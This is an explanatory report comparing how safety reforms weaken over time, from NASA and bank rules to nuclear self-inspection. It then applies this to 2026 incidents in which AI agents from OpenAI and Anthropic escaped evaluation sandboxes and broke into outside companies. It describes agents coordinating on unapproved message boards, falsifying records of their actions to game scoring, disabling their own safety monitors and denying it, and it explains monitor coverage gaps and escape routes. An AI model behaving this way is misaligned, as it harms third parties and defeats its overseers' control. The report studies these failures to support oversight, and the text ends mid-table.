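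Michael Barr, who was in charge of bank supervision at the Fed, led its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In his covering letter (Federal Reserve, 2023), he called the case "textbook" mismanagement and also blamed supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. The review found that a change in supervisory policy had "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards" (quoted by bankregblog in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). It was more cautious about the rules themselves, stating that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

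Critics think even this blames the loosening too much. The law firm Davis Polk, which advises banks, compared the review with a separate report by the Fed's inspector general. On Davis Polk's reading, the inspector general blamed the looser rules for weaker supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and did not blame a less assertive supervisory culture. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* argues that the Fed should have blamed inflation and its own interest rate rises instead of the 2018 law.

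Higher interest rates explain why the bonds lost value, but all banks faced the same rates and most survived. The same objection applies to the 2018 law, because other banks of similar size also had lighter rules. This bank differed in its management and its reliance on uninsured deposits. The law may still be partly to blame, since bank rules exist largely to protect the public from badly managed banks. The looser rules probably left the bank weaker when the run came, but nobody has shown that the old ones would have saved it.

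Supervision can also weaken without a change in the rules. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and the agency that insures bank deposits said a staff shortage had made it too slow to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023). Barr promised at the time to revisit the rules for banks above $100 billion.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

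The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, following an executive order by President Joe Biden. The board was meant to investigate major cyberattacks as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. According to MeriTalk, the department's cybersecurity agency managed and paid for it. Its members were volunteers from government and private companies. In one report, they found that an intrusion into government accounts had been preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture.

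On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign that had reached at least nine telecommunications companies. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quotes the official reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The dismissed members could reapply.

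Four Democratic senators later asked the department to revive the board. A former Biden official who had helped create the board wrote in Lawfare that the administration had kept the executive order that established it but had appointed no new members. The board therefore still existed in law but had no members.

None of the four views of why safeguards weaken explains this case well. The attack was still under investigation, so there had been no quiet period to make anyone complacent, and a board of volunteers cannot have cost much. The department didn't single out the board, either. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked* (2025) notes that an aviation security committee created after the 1988 Pan Am bombing also lost its members. That committee had lasted more than thirty years, through several changes of government, before this government removed all its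 members in a day.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In April and May 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear executives decided they needed a way to help each other focus on safety, leaders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later told the NRC. The executives formally established INPO that December. By then, the President's Commission had concluded that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry had to set and enforce its own standards.

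INPO sends experienced plant operators to inspect every American nuclear plant. The plants fund INPO, and no law requires them to join. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that INPO works because the plants in effect insure one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers, the owners of other reactors have to contribute. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

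Suppose 100 reactors each have a different owner, and an accident costs $10 billion more than the plant's own policy covers. If the owners share this excess equally, each pays $100 million, so the other 99 have a strong reason to check how a careless plant is run. The careless owner would still lose its reactor, but it also pays only a hundredth of the excess, which weakens its reason to be careful. Shared insurance could therefore make plants less safe if nobody inspected them.

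Shared insurance was not enough to make the utilities create INPO either. A timeline from American Nuclear Insurers shows that the scheme began before the Three Mile Island accident, but the utilities founded INPO only afterwards. According to Devanney, the accident made them realise what they had agreed to.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member of INPO, and that the country has not had a nuclear accident since INPO was created. INPO is not solely responsible for this record, because the NRC also greatly expanded its requirements after 1979. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026), INPO's own representative gives most of the credit to the utilities. INPO has survived, but it keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential, so outsiders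 can't easily tell whether its inspections are as strict as they once were.

Camacho also reports that several companies planning new kinds of reactor are reluctant to join INPO. If they start operating without joining, INPO will not cover the whole industry, even though it is as strong as before. The insurance argument may be weaker for these companies, because the shared scheme covers large reactors and some of the new designs are small.

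### What separates the reforms that lasted

| | NASA's safety office | Bank rules | Cyber Safety Review Board | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 1986 | 2010 | 2022 | 1979 |
| Legal basis | Decision by NASA's head | Act of Congress | Executive order | None |
| Who pays for the checking | Mostly the programmes under review | Regulators with their own income | Homeland Security | The member plants |
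| Who can weaken it | NASA's managers | Congress and regulators | The administration | Its members |
| Do those it checks pay for one another's accidents? | No | Partly, through deposit insurance | No | Yes, in large accidents |
| Outcome | Survived, but weak by 2003 | Relaxed in 2018, except for the largest banks | No members after January 2025 | Still working |

A basis in law did not guarantee that these reforms would last. Congress loosened the bank rules, which had the strongest legal basis, while INPO, which has none, is still working. A statute does not protect a monitor's members, either. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that the White House also asked the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Congress had established by law, to resign. But a law does slow changes down, since loosening the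 bank rules took a vote in Congress, whereas one memo removed all the cyber board's members.

The difference may depend on whether an organisation can reduce its own inspections. A shuttle manager with a tight budget could buy less safety work, but a nuclear plant that wants easier inspections has to persuade INPO's other members or leave, which would put its insurance at risk. Funding doesn't explain the difference, because both INPO and NASA's safety offices depended on money from the organisations they inspected.

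Shared liability is the most appealing explanation for INPO's survival, but banks also pay for one another's failures, through deposit insurance premiums, and this did not prevent the loosening of 2018. Perhaps the cost is spread too thinly among thousands of banks, or perhaps it matters that banks have no inspectorate of their own.

Four cases can suggest such explanations but can't establish any of them. If a feature had nothing to do with survival, and a coin toss decided whether each reform had it, the feature would still separate INPO from the other three one time in eight. The chance that at least one of four such features would do so is 41 per cent, and with ten features it is 74 per cent. The four cases are also well known, and a fair test would need a list of all the bodies and rules created after, say, a hundred accidents, including forgotten ones.

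### Reforms that had done their work

Someone who thinks relaxing safeguards is often justified could object that a reform can end without having failed. It may have solved the problem that led to it, and keeping it would then only add clutter.

This is partly true of NASA. After Challenger, engineers redesigned the booster joints, and none of the 110 later shuttle flights was lost to a joint failure. Inspections aimed only at the old joint could reasonably have ended. A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration also found that NASA had made its early cuts mainly through greater efficiency. But the safety office was supposed to catch later problems, including ones nobody had thought of in 1986, and that work would be needed as long as the shuttle flew.

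The objection is weaker for the banks. Supporters of the 2018 law argued that the failure of a medium-sized bank would not endanger the whole system. But when Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government guaranteed even its uninsured deposits because it feared the panic would spread. The objection fails altogether for the cyber board, because the department dismissed the board's members before they could find out how the hackers had got into the telephone networks.

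## Had AI laboratories let containment weaken before July 2026?

In July 2026 the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. Neither company had an earlier accident of this kind to forget. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the company's case the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

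The companies may have relaxed their safeguards, let them decay, or left a coverage gap around these tests. The isolation may also have been as good as ever while the models became better at getting through it. Some evidence supports each explanation, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

### What OpenAI's staff noticed, and when

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, each working through a task by itself, issuing commands and writing out its reasoning. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But agents escaped isolation, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

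Staff from the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Several OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem before the attack. The dates below come from the technical report and a shorter post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

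| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
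| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked its agents to the intrusion the next day |

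The response on 5 July dealt with the damage that staff could see, much as NASA's response to the shuttle's first foam loss had. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board, but OpenAI kept the old storage, which preserved the evidence. Agents were on the internet again by the first minutes of 8 July and set up a new board that afternoon.

Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

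OpenAI therefore had warnings more than six weeks, two weeks, and six days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. OpenAI is not quite consistent about how serious this was. It concedes in the shorter post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it writes "could" instead of "should".

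The existing instrument worked on 27 June and people followed it to the right place, so more instruments would not have helped much. Better detectors would not have helped much on the Deepwater Horizon either.

OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff let the run continue. They may have expected to see hacking in a hacking test, and so taken an agent probing the network as a sign that the test was working. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. If staff were already used to this in June, that would be close to what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. But the researchers spoke to METR in late July and August, and may have been describing what they had learned since the attack.

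No outsider has checked this history. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to METR, the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost everything its team read dated from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented sightings that embarrass it, but it could more easily have left some out.

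### The argument that standards had slipped

Barkett and colleagues, writing after the incident, argue that AI companies show all four mechanisms that led to earlier disasters. Commercial competition makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who urge caution have to prove their case. Each release that goes well lowers the apparent need for caution with the next. Division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from the people who could act on it, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. The companies also write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis on the regulator's behalf.

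Structural secrecy fits the OpenAI case well. One team knew in late May that an agent was using a message board, but in July the leaders who approved the response did not know the board existed. The case fits less well with false assurance from past success, the mechanism Barkett and colleagues cite it to support. The published accounts do not show that OpenAI once guarded these tests more closely and then eased off because nothing had gone wrong.

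The argument also needs a baseline, because a safeguard can only decay from some earlier strength. The shuttle's O-rings had an original design standard to measure against. Barkett and colleagues say that AI has no mature safety standard, so whatever companies do becomes the standard. That may well be true, but if AI companies never had an original standard, their safeguards may have been weak all along. That would be just as dangerous, but the remedy would be to write standards rather than restore old ones.

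Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof", and that organisations that are learning could also lose safety staff and revise their safety policies. They also accept that AI companies know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The clearest relaxation before July was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company had published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not meet those requirements. The original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, was less blunt than its reputation: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety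 measures fall behind.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous commentary, also quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, it "could result in a world that is less safe". The new version still allows a pause, but Mentat says it depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leadership.

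Anthropic (2026) announced the change as an improvement, meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy has sections on published risk reports and external review. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with putting stronger safeguards in place under the old policy, but thinks it has now basically given up on hard commitments.

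Anthropic's argument is a version of the view that relaxing safeguards is often justified, and it has some force. A pause by one company sets that company back a long way and may not make anyone safer if its rivals ignore it. However, every developer that thinks it is more careful than the others can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. A pledge that lapses when competition becomes intense also protects people least when developers are under the most pressure to neglect safety. SUBSAFE's shipyards could not drop their rules because of competition, since the Navy enforced the rules from outside.

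Under the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed for policy changes, this revision counts against Anthropic because the company cited competition rather than new safety information. The contents page of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", and Barkett and colleagues predict that such provisions will become entrenched where standards are slipping. But the same revision added reporting and outside review, so a researcher would have to count it both for and against the company. Candour also hurts a company under this test, since one that cited new safety research for the same change would score better.

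There are now enough versions to start looking for a trend, which a single revision cannot establish. Anthropic lists four versions that took effect between February and May 2026, and four before that.

Nothing published links Anthropic's lost pledge to the July disclosures. The pledge governed when Anthropic would stop developing more powerful models and did not directly affect whether a particular test was cut off from the internet. It also cannot explain anything that happened at OpenAI. The revision shows that a leading company was willing to relax a safeguard under competitive pressure, which is evidence for the view that cost and workload weaken safeguards, but it does not show that the isolation of tests had weakened.

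### Monitors that did not cover the tests

The evidence for a coverage gap is more direct. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a program reads an AI model's written reasoning and looks for signs of unwanted behaviour. In March 2026 OpenAI was extending this to the coding agents its staff used. By July, OpenAI says, it was monitoring many of its most advanced training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding. It was not monitoring the evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

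On this account, monitoring was getting stronger in the places where OpenAI used it. The company says it had focused its monitoring on coding rather than research. It doesn't say why, but the choice would have made some sense, because coding agents work on the company's real systems every day, whereas a test inside a sealed environment seems to need less watching. If staff reasoned this way, they went without a monitor because they trusted the isolation, and little other protection remained when it failed.

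OpenAI had also left out other protections, some of them on purpose. Its public products have filters that block dangerous requests for help with hacking. ExploitGym ran without them because OpenAI wanted to know what the models could do at full strength. As with Piper Alpha's fire pumps, there was a real reason, but it justified leaving out only some of the protections. The filters would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning could have run throughout without lowering any scores.

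The agents also lacked the standing instructions and software that OpenAI includes with its models in its products. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding these could cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task by more than a factor of 100. The company calls the results preliminary, and "could" suggests that the reduction was not always so large. Still, the results indicate that OpenAI had tested its models in a considerably more dangerous state, and with less supervision, than when customers use them.

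The first messages between agents appeared in May, during training runs. OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs, but its accounts leave it unclear whether it was monitoring these ones. If it was, the monitors either missed the behaviour or raised alarms that nobody acted on, and the failure was worse than a coverage gap.

### Would the monitor have caught it?

OpenAI says that if the monitoring system it had in August had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

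The claim concerns the August system, and OpenAI had changed its monitors by then. OpenAI says that, while reviewing old transcripts, it used hindsight and "specifically improved our monitor's recall" for the kinds of behaviour in the incident. Recall is the share of bad cases that a monitor finds. OpenAI does not say in either account whether the monitor behind the "more than a day" claim had this improvement. If it did, OpenAI tested the monitor on behaviour it had already been improved to catch. The result would suggest that OpenAI could catch a repeat of the same incident, but it would be little evidence of how well the July monitor worked or how the new one would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

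OpenAI could settle this by running the July version of the monitor, unchanged, on the same transcripts.

OpenAI also claims less warning than the timeline allowed. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and Hugging Face's systems first disclosed confidential information at 4.38 a.m. on 11 July, both in Universal Time. A monitor would have given more than three days' notice if it had caught the first escape, and two and a half if it had caught the first message on the new board. OpenAI claims only "more than a day", so either it is being cautious or the monitor would have missed some of the early activity.

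The claim also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every run would have perfect recall but be useless. Suppose a company makes 141,000 test runs, six of which go badly wrong, and a monitor catches all six but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff would receive about 1,410 false alarms and six real ones, so only one alarm in 236 would be real. As at Three Mile Island, staff could hardly treat each alarm as a sign of something new. In OpenAI's case, hundreds of agents were misbehaving by 11 July, so the real alarms would have stood out by then, but far fewer agents were misbehaving on 8 July.

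Staff who heard about a message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, decided that the run could continue. One more day's warning would have prevented the attack only if the people who received it had decided differently.

METR's outside investigation does not confirm the claim. METR states that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was out of scope and that its team did not see OpenAI's report before publication. But some of its findings bear on whether reading the agents' reasoning would have worked.

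Much of the evidence is encouraging, because a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have found plenty of signs of misconduct. Agents wrote openly that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions to fool the test's automatic scoring, but they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning.

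The record of the agents' actions was less dependable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it had, in which agents had falsified part of what they appeared to do. The cases it saw were small experiments. But OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. The monitors may use different logs from the ones METR received, but neither account explains the discrepancy. This matters because false logs can cause a monitor to miss an accident even when the monitor itself works perfectly.

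METR's experience provides some further evidence about automated readers. Its team had far too much text to read, so it relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These reviewers missed several cases of falsified actions, including some by the agent that had founded the main message board. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, a reviewer failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because reconstructing a week of events from old transcripts is harder than spotting one suspicious act, but it is a reason for somebody else to test the claim.

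### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic did not know about three incidents of its own until it went looking for them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests involving outside evaluation environments and had then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

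Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest of the three incidents to April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day. It had found all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and that six were affected.

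So the evidence of the first break-in had sat in Anthropic's files for about three months, though the company took no more than two days to find it. Its monitoring had survived in the sense that the record was intact, but nobody had been reading it for signs of a break-in. Two of the three victims had not noticed either, according to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

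*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the access to a misconfigured test. The test environments should have been sealed off and their targets fictional, and the models at first took the real systems for part of the exercise. The failure was a coverage gap if the environments had been open to the internet from the beginning, or decay if somebody had opened a sealed environment by changing its settings. Only a history of the settings could show which happened, because the transcripts would look the same in both cases.

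Three incidents may also be an undercount. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) notes that the review looked specifically for internet access from inside the tests. Such a search could miss agents that exchanged messages without leaving the test environment, which is how OpenAI's trouble began.

### Stronger models behind the same wall

OpenAI's main explanation for the isolation failure is that the hazard had grown. The company says that it "had tested and validated this sandbox", the sealed environment in which the agents ran, and that the models got out through previously unknown flaws. Piper Alpha's firewall had become inadequate in a similar way.

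Some evidence supports this besides OpenAI's word. OpenAI later reviewed one training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Hindsight may have affected how many cases the monitor found, but it is less likely to have caused the rise, since OpenAI presumably applied the same monitor to the whole run.

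However, "tested and validated" describes the isolation before late May, when staff saw it fail. After that failure, it needed new testing, whatever the earlier results. OpenAI made repairs on 5 and 6 July, but they held for less than two days.

Isolation between the agents had never been strong. OpenAI says agents built the original message board without exploiting any flaw, and METR understands that the service they used was not designed to keep its users apart. This was a limit of the original design, like the height of Bhopal's water curtain, and it made the other weaknesses worse. A thousand isolated agents must each find a way out, but once they can exchange messages, one agent's success is enough for all of them, and containment fails for the whole group from a common cause.

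The earlier leaks may also have made the models more dangerous. The research model was trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access, and training rewarded some of the cheating that resulted. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to what the model did in July. If so, weak containment partly caused the growing hazard, unlike at Bhopal, where a leaking tank did not make the gas better at escaping.

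The difficulty of the tasks and the amount of reasoning allowed also mattered. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part, and it had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do. A sandbox that had held during shorter runs on solvable tasks had not really been tested under these conditions.

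Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a trial of 1,000 runs would have a 96 per cent chance of showing no problem, and a company would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one escape. In reality the six runs were concentrated in three misconfigured set-ups, so checking the settings would have found the problem much sooner than running more trials. But a sandbox could pass a test that looks adequate and still fail when a company runs tens of thousands of agents in it, as OpenAI did in July.

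The coverage gap and the decisions to carry on after the early warnings therefore best explain why nobody caught OpenAI's agents in time. The growing hazard is a plausible reason for the first escape, but it hardly excuses the later ones. The claim that isolation decayed has the least evidence, partly because neither company has published how its isolation performed in earlier years.

Both companies could fill that gap by searching their records of older tests in the same way and publishing the number of runs and escapes for each month and model. All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in April or later. If the runs it reviewed had been spread evenly over the year to July, and the risk had been constant, the chance of all three falling in the last four months would be 1 in 27. That would hint at stronger models or looser settings, but the timing would not be evidence of either if most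 of the runs took place in those months. Lowenstein Sandler rightly warns that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern for the industry.

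## What AI laboratories did with monitoring after the July 2026 incidents

Both companies stopped some of their work when they discovered the break-ins. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Over the next few months OpenAI paused training twice and made monitoring compulsory for the kind of test that had gone wrong, but another of its models still reached the internet.

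### The August pause and the new monitoring rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The pause covered only the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. The company cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own risk framework. Its largest planned training run was also on hold, and remained so on 26 August. OpenAI later said that some other research had continued. In August, Anthropic's position was that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

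OpenAI meant its change to monitoring to be permanent. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, for any purpose. These requirements, if followed, would close the gap that left the July tests unmonitored.

Under the new procedure, the monitor pages staff if it detects what looks like a serious breach. OpenAI expects them to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff let the run continue after an alert.

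In the earlier example of 141,000 runs and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, however, staff would spend about 700 hours on 1,410 false alarms, at half an hour each. They might begin to dismiss alarms out of habit. OpenAI uses several layers of automated review to reduce the number that reach a person. Another problem, raised in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), is that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

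OpenAI says that monitoring its agents takes roughly 20 units of computing for every 100 used to run them. If it switched the monitors off, the same chips could immediately do about 20 per cent more of the agents' work. The company says it won't bill customers for monitoring, so it has to absorb the cost.

Under the cost and workload view, this is the kind of safeguard that is likely to weaken. Cutting monitoring would bring an immediate saving that is easy to measure, while nobody would get credit for an attack that the monitors prevented. The cost of monitoring also varies a good deal between workloads, and the workloads where a manager could save the most are not necessarily the safest to leave unmonitored.

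### Another escape in September

In August OpenAI described new controls under which no single compromise should be enough to open a route to the internet. On 20 September isolation failed again when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI was still introducing its new security requirements, so they may not have fully covered this run.

The monitor did much better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September alert is the best evidence so far that the new monitoring works, because the escape was real. But it is one case reported by the company, and an escape the monitor missed might not appear in the record at all.

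OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days. During the pause, it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed with internet access barred.

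This was a demanding proof test, and it found faults that an ordinary check of the settings would probably have missed. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, so a harder way may exist. The result will also go out of date faster than a relief valve test would, because the next model may be better at escaping than the agents that ran this test.

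One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so people using the released versions remained unprotected for months after the fix.

### How good the monitors were, and how much they cover

On 29 October OpenAI described its monitoring in more detail and reported a new replay of the July attack. It said its current monitors would have sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Those figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own timeline, which puts more than three days between the first escape and the breach. The company may be counting from a later escape or to an earlier breach. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) notes that nobody has published an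 independent check of the replay.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an outside assessment of the older monitors. Between 21 July and 11 August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research examined the system as it stood up to 21 July. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The monitors OpenAI had running before the attack were therefore less dependable than a list of monitored workloads would suggest. OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

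The October description also leaves some doubt about coverage. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every training run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as Astra, but only "most" workloads for the wider group of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. Business Today says more simply that OpenAI monitors all frontier training runs and evaluations.

The difference could matter because the research model that led the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably falls in the wider group. OpenAI's August rule required it to monitor all tool-using training and evaluations at that level. The unmonitored remainder may involve no tools or only weaker models, which the rule would allow. Otherwise, OpenAI had either not yet fully carried out the rule or already loosened it.

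### When the thing being watched can alter the monitor

In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened or removed monitoring during internal coding work, and that one had denied doing so, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

In the industrial accidents, people switched alarms off, as they did with the temperature alarm at Bhopal, or floods and explosions destroyed them. An AI agent with access to a company's software may itself be able to change the program that monitors it, and could do so just before it misbehaves.

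Ordinary coverage figures can hide gaps that coincide with misconduct. Suppose a company makes 10,000 runs, 20 of them involve serious misconduct, and the monitor is off in 100. If the gaps are unrelated to the misconduct, the company should expect about one serious case to go unwatched in every 50,000 runs. But if agents removed the monitor in ten of the 20 serious cases, and it was off in 90 other runs, half the serious misconduct goes unwatched even though coverage is still 99 per cent.

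OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and left two possibilities open. The agents may have followed instructions overzealously and undermined the monitoring as a side effect of completing their tasks, or the models may have a specific tendency to evade monitoring. The denial doesn't settle the matter, since models also make false statements about their work by mistake.

A large enough set of runs could help to distinguish overzealousness from evasion. If agents are only overzealous, they should remove monitors about as often in harmless work as in work that breaks the rules. In the example, they removed or lacked monitoring in fewer than 1 per cent of harmless runs and 50 per cent of serious ones, which would point strongly to evasion. But OpenAI could make this comparison only if it had a record of the unmonitored runs and the agents could not alter that record.

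Under both explanations, part of the practical remedy is to put the monitor out of the agents' reach and to make work stop when the monitor is absent. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI has built a central stop system that halts research work if the system itself fails. At Bhopal, by contrast, production did not depend on the scrubber or the flare being ready. However, a fault in the stop system can interrupt a great deal of legitimate work, which gives staff a reason to want a way around it. The Deepwater Horizon had an automatic power cut-off based on a similar principle, and its crew reportedly left it in bypass for five years.

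### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks.

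On the critical reading, OpenAI broke up the group that could see all the risks together, a few weeks after an attack it had missed partly because one team's knowledge never reached another. OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety teams, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company reason to look lean. On the favourable reading, a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who sit with the engineers may learn of trouble sooner. OpenAI also slowed its training in August, after the reorganisation, so somebody still had the authority to do so.

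NASA's experience suggests that the reporting line matters more than where safety staff work. Its safety staff worked closely with the shuttle engineers but depended on the shuttle programme for funding. OpenAI says it has written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If those rules let the risk specialists stop a run over the objections of the people who need it finished, the reorganisation may have done little harm.

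### Outside assessors with limited access

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the plan to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

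| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
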